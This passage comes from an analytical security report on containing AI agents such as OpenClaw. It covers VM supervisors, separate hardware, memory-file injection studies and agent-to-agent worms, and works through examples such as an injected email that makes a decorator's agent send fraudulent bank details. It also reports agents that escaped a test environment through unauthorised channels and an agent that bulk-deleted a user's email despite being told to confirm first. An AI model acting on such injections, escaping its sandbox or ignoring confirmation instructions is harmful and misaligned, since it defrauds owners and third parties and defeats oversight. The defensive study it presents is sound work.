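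All of this runs on an ordinary Linux computer without administrator rights and adds about 5 milliseconds when a command starts. Sandlock enforced its policy in all ten checks of files, network access, separation between stages and resource limits. Those checks confirm that the rules work but don't show whether they withstand an attack. Multikernel also has a stake in the results, since Sandlock competes with other ways of confining agents.

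A policy protects a system only while the program enforcing it is uncompromised. Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel and Sandlock's supervisor, and leave kernel flaws out of scope. They recommend a microVM for running code from several customers who may be hostile to one another. The Cowork flaw reported in July 2026 shows how rules that depend on a kernel fail once an attacker controls that kernel.

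This reply is stronger when agents are more capable. Attackers used to need to know how to break out of a sandbox. If the agent can find a way out by itself, the attacker only needs to write an injection that gives it the goal of escaping.

Some invented figures show how the two arguments fit together. Suppose that out of 100 hijackings, 20 do harm through permitted operations and one does harm by breaking the boundary. Perfect hardware would prevent one of the 21 harmful hijackings. A tighter policy that cut the 20 to two would prevent 18, and breaking the boundary would then account for one of the remaining three. For most organisations, it seems right to fix the policy first and then strengthen whatever enforces it. Those that run highly capable agents, or give agents access to very valuable data, have reason to do both at once.

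Other designs move enforcement away from the agent too. NVIDIA combines OpenShell with security functions built into its BlueField-4 hardware, and Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a network card with its own processor could take over the Airlock VM's job. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes going much further, with separate processor cores for the AI model and the hypervisor, and physical fail-safes such as a mechanism that disconnects the data centre's network cables. Intel and AMD processors are more widely available than Arm CCA, but moving Airlock to them would require changes that depend on those companies' cooperation.

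### The six kinds of damage

Airlock's strongest protection against disclosure is that an agent cannot send data over the network to an unapproved destination, even after taking over its VM's kernel. The agent can still send any file it has read to an approved destination. An agent that cooperates with a hostile host could also leak data slowly through the remaining covert channels.

The file rules limit what a hijacked agent can delete or change, though the agent's kernel could misreport which account it is acting for. The rules don't protect files that the agent needs to edit. The log would show any deletion or write by the agent, which helps an investigation, but restoring the contents requires a backup.

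An attacker who controls the agent's VM cannot copy the user's passwords and tokens from it. They can still misuse the accounts, because the supervisor adds the real token to any request that the policy permits. If the user has allowed the agent to send email, for example, the attacker can send email from the user's account, with the supervisor acting as a confused deputy.

Airlock makes one form of persistence harder for attackers. Several attacks on coding agents worked by changing settings to loosen the sandbox, but Airlock keeps its policies in a VM that the agent cannot write to. However, an injection saved in a writable document or in the agent's memory files would still be there in the next session, because the agent VM's file system is permanent.

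Airlock effectively limits an attack's spread over the network, because the agent's VM can reach the host's network and other machines only through the supervisor. An agent can still post an injection to an approved service where other agents will read it.

The design does not address corrupted answers. If an injection on the supplier's website led the agent to report an unpaid invoice as paid, every request would still have followed the policy and the log would still be accurate.

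## OpenClaw, a personal agent on a computer of its own

Airlock keeps a user's passwords from a hijacked agent, but the agent can still send any email the policy allows. Handling email is one of the main jobs people give OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent released in November 2025. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes it as most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, including the inbox, calendar, files, browser and chat apps. OpenClaw can also act without being asked, based on what it has stored about its owner.

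OpenClaw can run shell commands because it began as a way to use a coding agent through WhatsApp, according to Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*. Owners can add skills, which are packages of instructions and code, and many of these come from a public registry called ClawHub. A hijacked OpenClaw could do a lot of damage on a computer full of private files, so some owners run it on a second computer. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* lists the Mac mini (a small desktop computer) and the Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) among the options and rates their isolation as medium.

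### Microsoft's guidance

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off ordinary work and personal computers. It adds that most organisations may do best not to deploy it at all. For those that want to try it, Microsoft sets a minimum:

1. Run it in a dedicated VM or on a separate physical device that nobody uses for daily work, and treat that environment as disposable.
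2. Create accounts, access tokens and data for the agent alone, and give it nothing sensitive.
3. Regularly check its saved instructions and memory for rules that nobody meant to add.
4. Back up its state, so that a rebuild is quick.
5. Reinstall it regularly, and immediately if it behaves strangely.

Microsoft also recommends restricting the machine's outbound connections to known destinations. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, warns that OpenClaw has limited built-in security controls and that users must be ready to add their own.

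Someone who buys a Mac mini for OpenClaw has followed the first piece of advice. The second is harder to follow because an agent can't manage its owner's email without access to it.

### What the second computer protects

The main computer holds the owner's documents, the passwords saved in the browser and the programs she uses every day. A hijacked agent on another machine cannot open any of them, even if it takes over that machine's kernel. The owner doesn't have to write a policy for this protection, because the files aren't on the agent's machine.

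She can easily undo some of this isolation. If both computers are on the home network, the agent can try to connect to her main computer and may find a shared folder. If she signs in to the same cloud drive on both, her documents appear on the agent's machine, and anything the agent deletes there may disappear from her main computer too. Browser synchronisation can also copy her saved passwords to the agent's machine.

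The agent's own credentials are also on the second machine. Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester cited by Krebs on Security, warned that if an owner exposes a misconfigured OpenClaw control page to the internet, outsiders can read every credential the agent uses. They don't need prompt injection to do this, and running the agent on a separate computer doesn't prevent it.

### What changes with the owner's accounts

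Email, calendars, chat histories and money are mostly on other companies' servers. Once the owner logs the agent in to these services, it can reach them from any computer.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, described how her OpenClaw agent began deleting her email in bulk, although she had told it to "confirm before acting". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on. This was a malfunction, not an injection, but it shows that an agent can do damage outside the computer it runs on, in this case to her mailbox.

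Thoughtworks points out that read and write access to an inbox completes Willison's "lethal trifecta", since the inbox contains private data and text from strangers, and the agent can send data out by email. If the agent also has access to a chat account, an attacker can write to friends who trust the sender, and with a payment account the attacker can spend money.

Suppose a self-employed decorator runs OpenClaw on a Mac mini and has logged it in to her business email.

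1. A stranger sends her an enquiry that contains an injection.
2. OpenClaw checks the inbox on a schedule and adds the enquiry to the model's context. The decorator hasn't opened it.
3. The model produces a tool call that searches her sent mail for unpaid invoices, then more calls that write to each customer with new bank details.
4. Software on the Mac mini carries out the calls using her login. An egress rule that permits her mail provider doesn't stop them.
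5. The provider finds the login valid and delivers the messages.

Her customers receive emails that really come from her usual address, some as replies in existing conversations. The files on her main computer are untouched. Wiping the Mac mini would not recall the emails or return any money that customers had sent to the attacker.

### Reaching a resource and being allowed to use it

CoSAI separates sandboxing, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, from bounded authority, which determines what the agent may do there. The two can be confused in this example. CoSAI illustrates the difference with an agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class in Australia. The case involved no prompt injection. The agent used access it had legitimately received, and the gym's system didn't check whose reservation the agent was cancelling.

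CoSAI wants each permission to specify who is acting, what they may do, to which resource and under what conditions. A permission might allow the decorator's agent to reply to a customer who has written that week, up to ten times a day, and to do nothing else with her mail. Hardy's capabilities work on the same principle.

The service has to enforce such a limit, or a mediator has to enforce it before the request arrives. A carefully worded permission would not have protected the stranger's booking if the gym's servers didn't enforce it. Owners can't rewrite their providers' systems, so they have three rougher controls.

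| Control | Effect on the decorator's case | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate email account for the agent | It cannot write from her address or search her old mail | It can disclose whatever she forwards to it, and write to strangers |
| Spending limit on the agent's card | None, because the customers lose the money | It can spend up to the limit |
| Approval before each email leaves | She can stop the false bank details | She may approve without reading |

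A separate account gives the most protection and requires the least attention. It is less convenient, since she has to forward messages and customers get replies from an unfamiliar address. Read-only access to her real mailbox is a compromise that protects her less. The agent couldn't send the false invoices, but it could read password-reset messages, and with a browser it might use them to take over other accounts.

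A spending limit works best as a total. A cap of £20 per purchase still allows 50 purchases totalling £1,000, while a prepaid card loaded with £100 limits the loss to £100. The card issuer enforces the limit, so no wording in a message can change it.

Approval suits irreversible actions. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends explicit authorisation for external and destructive actions and very little friction for routine, reversible ones, partly to avoid approval fatigue. By that standard, the agent could label or draft an email freely but would need permission to send one or to empty the bin. The software that sends the email has to enforce the rule, because a model can fail to follow an instruction, as happened with Yue's "confirm before acting". The approval request should show the recipient and full text of each email, because "Send 14 replies?" wouldn't reveal the bank details.

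### How often planted instructions took effect

OpenClaw keeps information between sessions in ordinary files. AGENTS.md holds its standing instructions, MEMORY.md its long-term memory, USER.md a profile of the owner, and SOUL.md its persona and limits on its behaviour. OpenClaw also keeps its installed skills. It reloads these files and skills in later sessions, so an attacker who gets a sentence into one of the files may not need to send another message.

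Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, tested this with a system that uses a language model to write the attacks. For each case, the model invents an ordinary task, an attacker's goal, and the files and working web pages that the task needs. The researchers built a fixed set of 330 cases and split persistent attacks into two stages:

- The inject stage starts with clean files. The attacker's text is in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the attack succeeds if the agent copies the malicious instruction into a stored file or installs a malicious skill.
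- The trigger stage starts with the instruction already in place. The attack succeeds if the agent performs the attacker's action while doing a later, harmless task.

Each stage has 30 cases for each of the four files, 30 for skills, and 30 ordinary injections that act within one session. Software determines the result by checking files and application records, rather than the agent's reply, after the run.

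The table gives the trigger results for OpenClaw, as the percentage of cases in which the agent performed the attacker's action.

| Location of the instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 60.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| MEMORY.md | 43.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| USER.md | 56.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 90.0 |
| SOUL.md | 20.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
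| Installed skill | 43.3 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| All five | 44.7 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 90.7 |

With 30 cases per cell, differences of ten or fifteen points between files may be due to chance. The high figures for AGENTS.md are more convincing because that file ranked first or close to first with every model. GPT-5.4's 20% for SOUL.md is less reassuring because the agent also completed only five of the user's own tasks in those 30 cases.

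Li and colleagues kept a case only if the attack had already succeeded in a trial with DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenClaw, so these percentages don't estimate how often a typical attack would work. Of the trigger cases their system generated, 46.1% qualified, and DeepSeek's 90.7% is partly a result of this selection. For the other three models, the table shows how often attacks that had worked on DeepSeek also worked on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had newer models by October 2026.

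Even so, stored instructions seem to be more dangerous than ordinary injections. On AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in no more than 1% of cases. In the new set, Codex acted on stored instructions in 65% of cases and on ordinary injections in 23.3%. The gap was much smaller for Claude Code, at 21.7% and 16.7%. A likely reason is that an agent loads these files as its own guidance, so the model has less reason to treat a sentence in them as coming from outside.

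Planting the instruction also worked often, in 54.7% to 81.3% of OpenClaw cases depending on the model. If the two stages were independent, the whole attack would succeed about 29% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 43% with Sonnet 4.5. But the researchers didn't run the stages in sequence, and an agent might store a weaker version of the instruction than the one they planted.

Each run had its own isolated container, but this didn't stop the agent from changing its own memory. An owner could make AGENTS.md and SOUL.md read-only, in line with NVIDIA's advice on configuration files, but MEMORY.md has to remain writable or the agent can't remember anything new.

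Some agents designed for security performed the attacker's action less often in the trigger stage. SeClaw did so in 10.5% of cases on average, compared with 69.2% for OpenClaw, but it also completed fewer of the users' tasks, 50.2% compared with 72.9%.

### Wiping the machine and wiping the memory

A planted instruction can stay inactive for a long time. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) had agents save rules from a set of documents, one of which told them to forward outgoing email to an attacker. The test software then erased the chat history but kept the memory, and ran two unrelated sessions. GPT-5.4 sent the attacker nothing in 40 runs when it was next asked to draft a status email, but it sent the attacker data in all 20 runs of a follow-up test that asked it to send an email instead. The email tools were simulated, but the result is a reason not to treat a month without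 incidents as evidence that an agent's memory is clean.

Reinstalling the operating system removes malicious programs, but an injection in the agent's memory survives if the owner then restores that memory. Most owners will want to restore it, because it holds everything the agent has learned about them. Microsoft notes that a backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder captures the agent's working state without its credentials. Leaving out the credentials makes the backup safer to store, but restoring it would presumably bring back any injection the agent had saved before the backup.

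Disposable cloud machines have the same problem. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes Moltworker, Cloudflare's design for running OpenClaw in a small VM that disappears after each task. The agent's state is kept in separate storage, so a poisoned memory could remain after one VM is gone and be loaded into the next.

| What the attack left behind | Does wiping the computer remove it? | Further step needed |
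|---|---|---|
| A malicious program or changed system setting | Yes, in most cases | None |
| An instruction in the agent's memory | Only if the owner doesn't restore it | Start with an empty memory, or use a backup from before the attack |
| A stolen password or token | No | Change or revoke it at the service |
| An outside app's new access to an account | No | Withdraw the access at the service |
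| The original message | No | Delete it from the mailbox |

The last row matters because an agent can pick up the same instruction again. Another of Leong's tests removed the tool that agents used to read back what they had stored. This stopped the attack with eight of nine models in the main experiment, but in a separate check, three models rebuilt the instruction from the original documents in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs.

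To choose a backup from before the attack, the owner has to know when the attack happened. She can read the files, which are plain text, but a line such as "copy the accountant on all invoices" looks like something she might have said herself.

### Passing an injection from agent to agent

Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) starts from an incident at OpenAI that year, in which agents used a shared package server as a message board, divided up work and escaped their test environment. OpenAI confirms that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will pass on self-replicating injections, which are pieces of text that make each agent that reads them copy them to other agents.

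He concludes that these are the two halves of a worm, an attack that spreads from one system to the next without further help from its author. In the passage that Willison quotes, Green imagines one spreading between different people's personal agents. The worm can spread without any agent breaking out of its sandbox, because each agent uses a service its owner has approved, such as email or a chat app.

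*Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) has the structure that Green describes. It runs OpenClaw and two other agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and connects them through a shared chat server. gVisor can keep one agent away from another's files, but the chat server delivers text between them by design.

Green's argument is weakest where it extends from OpenAI's agents to personal ones. OpenAI's agents were working on related tasks in the same company's infrastructure, so one agent's messages were likely to be useful to another. Personal agents run different models for different owners, and a message from a stranger's agent may be irrelevant to the task.

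A worm can keep growing only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. That average is *R* = *c* × *a* × *h*, where *c* is the number of people each hijacked agent writes to, *a* is the share of them whose messages an agent reads, and *h* is the chance that the message hijacks that agent and makes it pass the text on.

Suppose an agent writes to 50 people and *h* is 10%. If 5% of those people have an agent reading their messages, *R* is 0.25 and the outbreak soon ends, reaching an average of 1.3 agents including the first. If 30% do, *R* is 1.5 and the outbreak can grow. These figures are invented, but they suggest that wider adoption could make a worm possible even if attacks don't improve. A planted memory would make this worse, because the agent could keep writing to new people in later sessions. A limit of ten recipients would reduce *R* in the second case to 0.3,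 so the bounded permission that protects the decorator would also protect other people's agents.

Some of this has already happened. OpenAI's agents influenced one another across separate sandboxes. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which hostile messages made OpenClaw agents poison their own AGENTS.md files, and the attack survived restarts and spread to other agents. Microsoft warns that on Moltbook, a site where agents read one another's posts, a single malicious post could reach many agents at once, though it would become a worm only if the agents reposted it.

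A worm that spreads between the personal agents of unconnected owners is still a prediction. In *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (5 March 2026), Lemmer-Webber pointed to an attacker who had compromised the software package for Cline, a coding agent, so that it installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 users' machines. She acknowledged that this wasn't quite a worm. Nearly seven months later, Green wrote that nobody had yet seen a self-replicating injection in the wild, but "months away" is too vague for that to refute her. Leong also did not demonstrate one model acting on an instruction that another had stored in a shared memory.

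### The best case for a separate computer

A second computer is most useful against an agent that can break software boundaries. According to the assessment Schneier quotes, even a VM's simulated display gives such an agent more to attack. Two physical computers share no hypervisor, kernel or folder. The flaw that exposed a whole Mac to a Cowork session could not have occurred between them, because it depended on a folder shared with the host.

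The boundary is also easy to understand. An owner who can't judge a sandbox policy can see which files she has copied to the Mac mini, and she can unplug it. A guest network, which many home routers offer, can keep the agent from contacting her other devices.

The case for a separate computer is strongest when the user also gives the agent its own accounts. If she logs it in to her main email and cloud drive, the second computer protects only the data outside those accounts, which for many people is the less valuable part. A VM in a data centre would also keep the agent off her main computer, and she wouldn't have to buy hardware, but she would have to trust the provider.

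### The six kinds of damage

A separate computer keeps the agent from disclosing files that exist only on the main one, but it doesn't protect the mailbox or the chat history. With a dedicated account, the agent can disclose only what the owner has forwarded to it or other people have sent it.

Files on the main computer are also safe from deletion and alteration, unless a cloud drive synchronises them. The agent can still delete or alter email and calendar entries, and the owner would then need the provider's bin or a backup to restore them.

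The second computer does not reduce the risk of account misuse, which is probably the greatest danger with a personal agent. Narrow permissions, spending limits and approvals reduce that risk if the service or a mediator enforces them.

A persistent injection is easier to deal with on a machine that the owner can wipe without losing her own work. But an injection can survive in OpenClaw's memory, the feature that people value, so a thorough clean-up also erases what the agent has learned.

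If the agent is on a separate network, it can't attack the owner's other devices directly, but it can still spread an injection through any service where it writes content that other agents read.

An injection in a web page might distort one answer, but a false claim saved in MEMORY.md, such as that a certain supplier is the cheapest, could affect every later recommendation. AutoRedClaw would not have counted most of these errors, because it checks files and application records rather than what the agent tells its owner.
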